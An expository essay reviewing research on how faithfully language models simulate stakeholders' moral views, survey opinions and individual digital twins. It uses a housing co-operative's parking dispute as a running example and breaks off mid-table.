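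Taking both sides helps to correct this. The average of GPT-4o's two partisan ratings is 2.56, close to its rating as an outsider. LLaMA's average is about 3.06, further from its outsider rating of 2.71. LLaMA's ratings also depended on the order of the two possible answers, which has no moral content. When Liu and colleagues reversed that order, its outsider rating rose to 3.05, a change almost as large as the one from speaking as the opponent.

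Retelling a story in another voice can have a similar effect. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite each post in several ways and compared four other models' verdicts on the originals and the rewrites. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

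Small changes to a post, such as adding an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as verdicts changed when the models were given the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary, so the change of narrator may not explain the whole difference. Even so, whoever describes the garden dispute to the model could influence its advice without getting any facts wrong.

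The format of the request mattered at least as much. On unaltered posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the prompt contained only the story, with no instruction to judge, the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and models tended to offer support and practical advice instead.

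The least stable verdicts were the ones that blamed everyone or no one. About half of these changed when the story was rewritten, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed only the other party. This suggests that a model's advice may also be unstable on decisions like the co-operative's, in which every group has a fair claim and nobody has done anything wrong. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not clearly steadier, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts across different formats. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may differ for current ones. A co-operative can easily check its own model by asking the same question in several formats and seeing whether the advice changes.

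### Speaking for someone who is torn

A model may also misrepresent a stakeholder by making that person sound too sure. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) pairs 345 serious dilemmas from fields such as medicine, business and journalism with descriptions of invented characters and what they value. Models were asked whether each character would find a certain action acceptable, and could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

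When a character saw both sides but cared more about one, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly 95% of the time. When the character cared about both equally, GPT-5 was right only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 51% in these cases, and the best of the 14 models scored 63%. Some models wrote that an action "might be acceptable" while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. The models also had trouble with characters who had changed their minds. When a character had become torn, accuracy was on average 43 points lower for the current view than for the earlier, firmer one.

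In the co-operative, a wheelchair user might want to keep the step-free route and also have somewhere for a visiting carer to park. A simulation that reduces these wishes to a firm "no" to parking removes a reason to look for option D, parking with a step-free path, which could satisfy both.

Lee and colleagues also found that models were less accurate when the question put them in the character's position than when it asked about the character from outside. This seems to conflict with *Skin-in-the-Game*, where imagining being each stakeholder was one of the most useful steps. The two results are compatible if the benefit in *Skin-in-the-Game* came from considering each stakeholder at all, rather than from speaking as them. Until someone tests both wordings on the same decisions, asking the model what a wheelchair user would think of the plan looks safer than telling it that it is a wheelchair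 user.

### Noticing everyone who is affected

Telling a model to reason from each stakeholder's viewpoint does not help stakeholders it fails to list. Sel and colleagues reported that, with their first prompt, the model listed all the labelled people more than 90% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. But they used short descriptions of everyday situations, in which most of the people involved are easy to identify.

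*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, for which 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Nearly two fifths of the criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies what matters in the case, including who is affected. GPT-5 met 56% of these criteria, Claude Opus 4.1 met 53% and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32%. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

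In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report that models from 2026 still scored well short of 100 on the full set of criteria, with 73 for Claude Opus 4.6, 72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70 for GPT-5.4. But they argue that such scores underrate the models, because an ordinary answer to a dilemma doesn't include everything the model could have mentioned.

To test this, Zhu and Lazar asked models to do what the philosophers had done and list what a good answer should cover. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists contained 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68% to 88%. This supports asking for the list of affected parties as a separate step, as *Skin-in-the-Game* does, and checking the final advice against it. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, also reached 81% on the listing task, up from 54% for its ordinary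 answers. Either small models have nearly as much knowledge about these dilemmas as large ones do, or the scoring gives long lists credit too easily.

Zhu and Lazar's other argument is less convincing. They judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in more general terms, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. Every model's score then rose by 17 to 21 points. Some of the original criteria were unfairly hard to meet because they combined several demands. But looser criteria are easier to satisfy whether or not the reasoning is good, and for stakeholders the specific point is often the one that matters. Almost any model planning a car park would meet the criterion "considers accessibility", but to protect the ten members who use the one step-free route, a model has to notice that the cars will block it.

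### Who decides what the right answer is?

All these scores measure agreement with people outside the dispute. The standard for the gun safe question was ordinary American opinion. Levine and colleagues chose the answers to their own stories, students checked the answers in *CLASH*, and philosophers wrote the criteria for *MoReBench*. Outsiders can judge some things well, such as whether an answer about mental health support leaves out the patients, or whether a verdict follows from the description of an invented character.

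But these benchmarks don't show whether real patients would recognize the views a model attributes to them, because no patients were asked. The people in Oregon who thought they would rather be dead than use a wheelchair would probably have marked that answer correct if a model had given it. To find the error, someone would have to show the answer to people who use wheelchairs. The co-operative could do this in an afternoon by giving its ten wheelchair users the statement the model wrote on their behalf and asking what is wrong with it.

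## How closely do simulated viewpoints match those of real groups?

National surveys record how thousands of people answered the same questions, along with their age, sex, education and politics. For large groups, such as a country's women or its over-60s, researchers can therefore often put the same questions to simulated personas and measure fidelity, which is how closely the personas' answers match those of the real people they represent.

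### Four measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is the gap between the average real answer and the average simulated one, but this gap can be zero even when almost everything else about the simulation is wrong. Suppose four drivers and four gardeners use a 0-to-10 scale to rate a proposal to lock the garden gate at night, and a model simulates the same eight people.

| | Real members | Simulated members |
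|---|---|---|
| Drivers' scores | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 7, 7, 9, 9 |
| Gardeners' scores | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 3, 3, 5, 5 |
| Average of all eight | 6 | 6 |
| Drivers' average minus gardeners' | −2 | +4 |
| Variation within groups | 5 | 1 |
| Share of variation explained by group | 17% | 80% |

The overall averages match exactly. But real gardeners like the proposal more than drivers do, while simulated gardeners like it less, so the simulation reverses the difference between the groups. It also gets the spread within each group wrong, because real drivers disagree with one another much more than simulated drivers do.

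The last row measures how much a person's group tells us about their answer. Statisticians call this share η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Variation here means the average squared distance from an average. Each real group's average is 1 point from the overall average of 6, so the variation between groups is 1 and η² is 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. The simulated groups' averages are each 2 points away, so the variation between them is 4 and η² is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

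The simulation in the table has two faults. Flattening means simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. Caricature means simulated groups differ from one another more than real groups do.

How much this matters depends on how the board uses the scores. If it only adds them up, it gets the correct total of 48. If it wants to talk to the people who most dislike the proposal, it will visit the gardeners, although a driver gave the lowest real score. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with three invented simulations that all reproduce a population's pooled answers perfectly. One gives every group identical answers, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has the right amount of difference but assigns it to the wrong groups.

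### Early promise and early doubts

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 detailed backstories of Americans and compared its answers with real survey data. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), these "silicon samples" came close to the real answers of subgroups in some surveys. That result suggested that researchers could survey a population in minutes and pay only for computing.

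The same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions in language models' output matched those of some demographic groups more closely than others. Da Silva and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that persona prompts do little to make a model more representative.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models portrayed these groups as more uniform than they are, and that a model speaking as a member of a group can sound more like an outsider's idea of that group than like its members. They explain that online text rarely states who wrote it, so a model learns about a group largely from text that mentions the group, much of which outsiders write.

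Outsiders' views are a particular danger for the co-operative because most writing about wheelchairs comes from people who don't use one, like the Oregon respondents who thought they would rather be dead than use one. Wang and colleagues add that persona prompts can treat an identity as if it fixed what a person thinks, which is a reason for caution even when the answers are accurate.

### Korean personas against national surveys

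In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 ready-made Korean personas eight questions from two national surveys, four on the environment and four on the country's low birth rate. Each survey had about 3,000 respondents. The personas were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each had a short life story. Each question offered two positions, such as state support for young families through tax breaks or through cash.

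The share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of real people by an average of 29 percentage points across all the demographic groups. On family support, 56% of Koreans preferred tax breaks, compared with 11% of personas from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. 61% of Koreans and nearly all the personas preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental leave pay.

The personas were no better at showing how groups differ. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women or young and old. The personas got the direction of the difference right in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in ten. Some of the real differences were tiny, so getting their direction wrong means little. But in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points, the personas got the direction right only 14 times and wrong 19 times.

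To measure how much answers varied within groups, the researchers used the original questionnaire, in which people chose their first and second preferences from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age band, education and region gave the same pair of answers 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two personas with the same characteristics.

Adding the life stories to the prompt did not make the model's answers more accurate. Without any persona, its answers to the eight questions were 41 points off on average. Stating a person's sex, age, education and region reduced the error to 30 points, and with the full story added it was 31. Taday Morocho and colleagues tested two small open models on the American part of the World Values Survey and found that persona prompts brought no clear overall improvement over prompts with no persona. The personas made answers worse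 on a few questions and for some under-represented groups.

Jang and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. They had asked for the model's single most likely answer, which can make a slight leaning look unanimous, but the gap was still 31 points when they let the answers vary at random. The other five models were 23 to 31 points off, and no model got more than 51 of the 110 directions right. American personas missed US survey results by 33 points, so the problem wasn't specific to Korea.

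### When politics explains too much

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses η² to test how strongly models tie opinions to identity. It draws 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, four models simulated about 100 real respondents from their demographic profiles.

One survey question asks Americans whether everyone is better off if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after it. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for a model. A reader of the simulation would wrongly conclude that opinion on banks divides left from right, when the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in them ranges only from 13%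 to 24% across seven political categories.

Those two questions are among the worst cases. In the typical comparison, group membership explained 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. The errors are still large enough to mislead someone looking for disagreement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the typical gap between groups more than twice its real size. When asked for single answers, it also got the most extreme group wrong in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

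Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a simple table of the most common answers among real people with similar demographics. No model predicted individual Americans' answers better than the table did, and on the international questions the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. A co-operative that surveyed its members last year may therefore learn more about their views by tabulating the results than by simulating the members, at least on the questions the survey asked.

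η² rises both when the simulated groups are too far apart and when their members are too alike, so a high value does not show which fault is present. Bang, Kim and Min measured the two faults separately in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026). They used demographic profiles that included party and ideology to simulate respondents to three American surveys. In the table below, 1 means the simulation matches real people.

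| Simulated relative to real | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread within each party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |

Two samples of real people differed from each other by less than 10% in the party gap and less than 5% in the spread, so chance can't explain these figures. The models exaggerated the difference between the parties and made the members of each party too similar. The last row shows that they also linked opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, more consistently than most real people do.

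The figures for GPT-6.1-Sol suggest that a more advanced model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Chen and colleagues likewise found at least as much exaggeration in larger models as in smaller ones. But the figures don't show that GPT-6.1-Sol is a worse simulator than the two smaller models, because they come from one survey and the model answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

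### Flattened inside, caricatured between

Some of this research reports that models erase the differences between people, and some reports that models exaggerate them. The same simulation can do both, because the erased differences are usually those within a group and the exaggerated ones are those between groups.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model turns each profile into a stereotyped "typical" response, which could produce both faults. Suppose 60% of drivers and 40% of gardeners want the gate locked. If every simulated person gives the majority answer of their group, the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100, and all disagreement within each group disappears.

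The same habit can hide a real difference between groups. If 60% of drivers and 55% of gardeners want the gate locked, every simulated driver and gardener will want it locked. If the model is wrong about what is typical of a group, the simulation can even reverse the difference.

In the Korean data, the personas understated one gender gap and exaggerated another. Among real people, 53% of men and 69% of women preferred flexible work to higher leave pay, a gap of 16 points. Among the personas, 99% of men and all the women did, a gap of one point. On tax breaks, the gap grew from one point among real men and women (57% and 56%) to 16 points among the personas (19% and 3%).

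Caricature is common, but da Silva and colleagues mostly found the reverse. They tested models on four questions from the World Values Survey, defining each group by a combination of country, survey year, sex, age, education, job and marital status. In 43 of 52 runs with unmodified models, the simulated groups differed from one another less than the real groups did. This happened in every run on happiness and political ideology. The other nine runs, all on religious attendance or trust in other people, exaggerated the differences between groups.

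The findings differ from those of Chen and colleagues partly because the two studies used different measures. Da Silva and colleagues measured the distance between groups directly, whereas η² rises when members of a group become more alike, even if the groups move no further apart. The choice of groups probably matters too, because there is a familiar stereotype of what Republicans think about gender roles, but not of how happy a married, employed woman in her forties is.

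Da Silva and colleagues found that models had a more persistent problem reproducing which groups answer alike. They ranked every pair of groups by how differently the two answered, once for real people and once for the model, and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the median score was 0.06 across 164 runs, some of which used models that the researchers had trained on German or Mexican survey answers. Median accuracy within each group was higher, at 0.83 out of 1, but predicting the survey's overall average for every group did at least as well in 157 of the runs.

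There are obvious stereotypes about what drivers and gardeners think of parking, so the co-operative should expect a simulation to caricature them. It should also worry that the simulation will flatten differences within each group, which would hide the few drivers whose preference for the split could overturn parking's majority.

Bang and colleagues tried to make a model's answers more varied by raising its randomness setting, telling it that people often hold mixed views, and adding backstories. These changes loosened the link between party and opinion, but they also made each persona inconsistent. Real people asked the same questions ten days apart mostly give the same answers. With these changes, personas from the Qwen model were only 33 to 59% as consistent as people.

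Bang and colleagues' method gives each persona lasting traits, such as how closely it follows politics, which values it holds and where it disagrees with its party. On all three surveys and with both open models, these personas matched the way real people's opinions go together more closely than six other kinds of persona with the same level of consistency. Their errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people. The method also corrects its answers using published survey results for each party, but nobody publishes such results for the members of a housing co-operative.

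### When the direction is right

The most favourable recent result comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026). Imam trained an open model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. Each result shows how one group, such as people in a certain age band, answered one question. Given the national result for a question, the model predicts how a particular group's answers differ from it.

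Imam tested it on 382 group differences from recent opinion surveys, and it got the direction right 84% of the time. A statistical model that applied each group's usual difference from the national average was right 77% of the time. The 84% is much higher than the Korean study's 49 out of 110 (45%), even though guessing would get about half right in both studies.

The difference must come from something that made the task easier, not from the special training. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 scored 79 to 83% without that training when Imam gave them the same input. For some groups they predicted exactly the national figure, which counted as half right. When they predicted a difference from that figure, they got its direction right 87 to 88% of the time.

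Imam's model probably benefited most from being given the national result. It only had to judge whether a group was above or below that figure, while a Korean persona had to produce an opinion without such a figure. Imam's test also asked about whole groups, so the model never had to answer as one person. The test scored only differences too large to be sampling noise, and it took them from survey series the model had already seen in training. The Korean personas, however, did no better when the differences were larger than five points.

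The national result also accounts for most of the accuracy. On a separate set of held-out questions, assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole puts about 5.6% of answers in the wrong place, and Imam's model reduces that to 4.5%. The two Claude models were more accurate than Imam's on new questions. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has released neither the model nor its training data, so other researchers can't repeat the main test. The Claude results make the finding easier to believe because they don't depend on the product.

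Jang and colleagues found something similar in a second test, using a 2017 Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Each persona was based on a real respondent's record, which included party and occupation. Before any discussion, the six models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where real groups differed by more than five points. They were much less accurate in estimating the level of support, with average errors of 10 to 32 points for each group. Nuclear power divides Korean parties, so knowing a persona's party helps a model predict which group is more supportive, but not what share of each group is in favour.

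Asking a model to describe a group may also work better than asking it to speak as the group's members. When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, the models' overall results on the American questions came much closer to the real ones, but the models still exaggerated the differences between groups.

A model may also contain more information about groups than its answers reflect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 169 combined identities such as "Asian and Hindu". In parts of the network, identities whose real members answer surveys similarly tended to have similar internal representations (correlation up to 0.63). But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Reading group information directly from one part of the network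 gave estimates 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. Even these estimates showed almost nothing about how the groups ranked on any particular question.

These results suggest that the co-operative's board could give the model the result of a vote by all members and ask how the wheelchair users' answers would probably differ, instead of having it play ten wheelchair users. The model's answer would still be a guess about a group that no national survey covers, but it would start from the members' actual votes.

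### Agreement, disagreement and training

Most of these studies use a handful of survey questions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, including opinion surveys, gambles and moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models. A model had to predict what share of people would choose each answer. Its score is essentially:

*S* = 100 × (1 − *d*(real, predicted) / *d*(real, even))

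Here *d* is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, and "even" means an equal share for every option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always predicts equal shares scores 0.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so it closed about 40% of the distance between an even guess and the truth. Ten models scored below 0, which is worse than an even guess. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally did better, so current models may well score higher. This is consistent with the finding that larger models caricature groups, because the main score can improve even if a model gets no better at representing the differences between groups.

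Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. They sorted the questions by how divided people were, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (answers are spread evenly over the options). Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at about 0.8, above which tuning made the models worse at predicting people's answers.

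A question with two answers reaches 0.8 when people divide about 76 to 24. The co-operative's choice between parking and the split, at 55 to 45, scores 0.99. People rarely need moral advice on questions where nearly everyone agrees, so they often ask a model about the questions on which training has made it less accurate about what others think.

The likely cause is the difference between the two kinds of training. A text predictor does best by giving some probability to everything people might write, including minority opinions. Instruction tuning rewards a model for finding a good response and concentrating on it. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning raises the score by about 6.5 points by making models better at following the task, and lowers it by 1.7 points by narrowing their answers. A tuned model is therefore still the better simulator for most purposes.

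The untuned models may have an advantage on divided questions partly because they spread their answers evenly. When people are split almost evenly, a model that does this will look accurate even if it has no information about them. A board probably already knows whether its members are divided, and if they are, it could get the same result by assuming an even split.

The five best models did reasonably well on a set of classic moral dilemmas, with scores from 44 to 71. But all five did worse than guessing an even split between the answers on the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare. The models were also less accurate when predicting a particular group instead of the whole population, by about one point for groups defined by sex, five for political groups and ten for groups defined by how religious people are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ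 most, so the loss on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

A different kind of training might preserve more disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Centaur kept the untuned model's ability to predict divided answers, but its overall score was only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version. Nobody has yet combined that ability with the higher overall score in one model.

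## Does real information about individuals make the simulation faithful?

Most personas in these survey studies were built from labels such as age, sex and party, so the model had to guess everything else. Researchers can instead build a digital twin, a simulation of one real individual based on that person's own answers or interview. This combines simulation with elicitation, because someone has to question the person first. A twin is only useful if those answers help it predict how the person would answer new questions.

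### A thousand interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story, then about family, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

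The repeat was needed because people don't always agree with themselves. Participants gave the same survey answer both times in 79.5% of cases, so a simulation can hardly be expected to do much better. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the share of a person's answers that the simulation gets right by that person's own consistency. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, gives these results for twins that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

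| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers right | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 77% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 88% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The researchers withheld each answer the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. In an earlier analysis with OpenAI's GPT-4o, normalised accuracy was 83% with interviews, 82% with survey answers, 86% with both and 71% with demographics.

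A score of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model can reach 77% while knowing almost nothing about individuals. Giving every participant the sample's most common answer gets 59.3% right, only about one point less than the demographic simulation. Demographics close about a twentieth of the gap between that 59.3% and people's own consistency, interviews close half, and interviews and survey answers together close two thirds.

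A shorter interview would have provided most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

More information didn't help with the money games, in which participants decided how much to share or how far to trust a stranger. None of the simulations predicted people's choices better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Park and two colleagues founded a company that develops such simulations, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

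### How to score 90% without knowing anyone

Suppose the co-operative's board wants to close the garden for six months of drainage work. Ninety members would accept this and ten would object, for personal reasons unrelated to whether they drive or garden. One simulation predicts that every member would accept. Another distinguishes between members and labels 20 as objectors, eight of them correctly.

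| | Majority answer for everyone | Tries to tell members apart |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 90% | 86% |
| Real objectors found | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Members wrongly labelled as objectors | 0 | 12 |
| Correlation with real answers | 0 | 0.5 |

Correlation here measures how well the simulated answers capture the differences between members. It is 1 if they match those differences perfectly and 0 if they give no information about them. (When every simulated answer is the same, the correlation is undefined, and researchers count it as 0.) The first simulation is more accurate, although the board could have produced it without a model. Normalising doesn't change which simulation scores higher, because it divides both scores by the same number. If members repeat their own answers 95% of the time, the normalised scores are 95% for the first simulation and 91% for the second.

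Something very similar happened with one of the real survey questions, which asks whether a police officer may hit someone for being verbally abusive. In the GPT-4o analysis, the simulation got 94% of answers right, which matched people's own consistency. But the correlation between its answers and theirs was −0.01, so its answers didn't help identify who held the minority view.

### Nineteen new studies

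*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on a much wider range of questions. The twins came from an existing dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 preregistered studies, for which they had fixed the measures in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

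| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (bare model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here gives credit for near misses, so even random answers score well. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over the bare model, and their improvement over demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. They improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people.

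Peng and colleagues name five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation:** twins stay too close to the bare model's answers. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping:** twins' answers are closer to those of simulations built from demographics alone than to those of the real person.
- **Representation bias:** twins are more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
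- **Ideological bias:** twins trust both other people and technology more than their human counterparts do.
- **Hyper-rationality:** twins know facts that the real people don't, and they reason more like textbook decision-makers.

### How both results can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The study that introduced the 500-question twins reported a normalised accuracy of 88%, about the same as for Park and colleagues' interview twins. So twins can score well on that measure and still be poor at predicting how people's answers to new questions will differ.

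Researchers can also correlate real and simulated answers in two ways, either for one person across many questions or for one question across many people. A high correlation is easier to get across questions. Nearly everyone in the co-operative would rate a working lift above a new sign for the gate, so a simulation that predicts this will correlate well with every member's answers, even without any information about that member. Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in Park's study were across questions, while their own 0.20 is across people.

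Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, measured both kinds in the same twins. Across 17 sets of tasks, the twins averaged 68% to 72% accuracy, depending on the model. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while most of those across people were below 0.30.

But the measures can't explain everything. The latest version of Park's paper also reports correlations across people, which were about 0.64 for the combined twins on survey questions with ordered answers. The more important difference is probably how close the questions were to what the model had been told. The General Social Survey asks about family, religion, work and politics, which people had talked about for two hours. Park and colleagues estimate that an interview directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten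 more. Someone's personality scores and views on pricing are much less useful for predicting how they will react to a hiring algorithm. The money games fit this explanation too, since little in a life story shows how a person will split ten dollars with a stranger.

Zhang and Ma's personality tests also support it. Twins given only the information most relevant to personality did nearly as well as twins given everything.

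The choice of model seems to matter less. Changing from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park's simulations by about four points, whether or not they included interviews. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and when they tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, no version produced a correlation above 0.23. If the co-operative wants twins of its members, a short conversation with each member about how they use the garden should therefore help more than a long personality test or a newer model.

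### The people who disagree

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to represent a dissenting stakeholder, because dissenters are too few to affect it much. The board needs to know how often the simulation is right about the people who disagree. Correlation across people is a better guide to this than accuracy, but it misses errors that affect everyone equally. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, while their twins answer 3 and 5. The order is right, but both answers are a point too high. In the drainage example, the second simulation is most useful as a list of 20 members to call, because those calls would reach eight of the ten objectors.

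Twins are also most likely to distort the answers of unusual people. Zhang and Ma found that twins' predictions were too low for people with high scores and too high for people with low ones. Predicting close to the average reduces the typical error, but it can make a minority disappear. In a scenario about whether to accept a vaccine, roughly 45% of people usually refuse, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did, depending on which of five models they ran on.

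How much this matters depends on the aggregation rule. If a simulation moves every member's score halfway towards the average for that option, the totals don't change, so the split still has the highest total. Parking still wins a majority vote. But the lowest score rises from 3 to 4.38 if the garden stays and from 2 to 4.43 under the split, so the worst-off rule switches from the garden to the split. Park's demographic simulations kept about 70% of the real spread in people's answers, and the combined twins kept 87%. Neither loss would change the choice here, but a closer decision could easily change.

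### What a few real answers buy

Two-hour interviews are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper sources of information. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write personas from real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to unrelated surveys, then used them to predict how demographic groups would answer five other surveys. The personas rarely did better than a prompt with a single label, such as "You are male", partly because the model often misjudged which groups a reviewer or shopper belonged to. Correcting these guesses improved the predictions.

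Personas based on answers to the same survey worked better, beating the single label once the model was given answers to at least 40% of the questions. Small groups gained most. The improvement was still modest. With 80% of the questions, the share of answers in the wrong place fell from 13.1% to 11.1% in one test and from 14.7% to 13.9% in another. The paper warns against using such simulations in place of real contact with stakeholders, especially those who are hard to reach.

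Another option is to survey a small pilot sample and train the model on it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Mean*, using a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They fine-tuned a small open model on 74 respondents' answers and had it predict the other respondents' answers from their profiles. The best version reproduced the overall spread of people's ability to tell true claims from false ones much better than prompting did. But the correlation between individuals' predicted and actual ability was only 0.37, not clearly above the 0.31 from prompting a model about one claim at a time without pilot data. Among the 215 conservatives, it fell to 0.17. That figure is uncertain because the group is small, but it shows why a board should check a simulation separately for each group it cares about.

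If the board only needs an average, it can leave the simulation as it is and correct the result. It simulates everyone, asks a few people the same question, and uses the gap between their real and simulated answers to adjust the total:

corrected average = *λ* × (average simulated answer) + average, among those asked, of (real answer − *λ* × simulated answer)

The weight *λ* sets how much the simulation counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose the simulated members give the split an average score of 5. The board asks 20 members for their real scores, which average 1.9 points higher than their simulated ones. With *λ* = 1, the corrected average is 5 + 1.9 = 6.9, close to the true average of 6.85.

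Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on three questions from American surveys about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers gave averages wrong by 35% to 86%. With 100 real answers and the best choice of *λ*, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%. When they divided 1,000 real answers between training the model and correcting it, the error was lowest when they used only 20% for training.

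The best *λ* averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the result depended mostly on the real answers and little on the simulation. At most, adding the simulation made 100 real answers as informative as 114 real answers alone. The models in this test were small or old, and a better simulator would get more weight. But a co-operative with 100 members would save very little work this way.

The correction also leaves each individual's simulated answer as wrong as before. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers on diet by the same amount, which reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. In the garden case, adding 1.9 points to everyone's score for the split would raise the wheelchair users' score from 2 to 3.9 even if the simulation had been right about them.

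### Asking, observing or imagining

People who are asked what they want may not be able to put it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared stated preferences, which people describe, with revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

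| What the model knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
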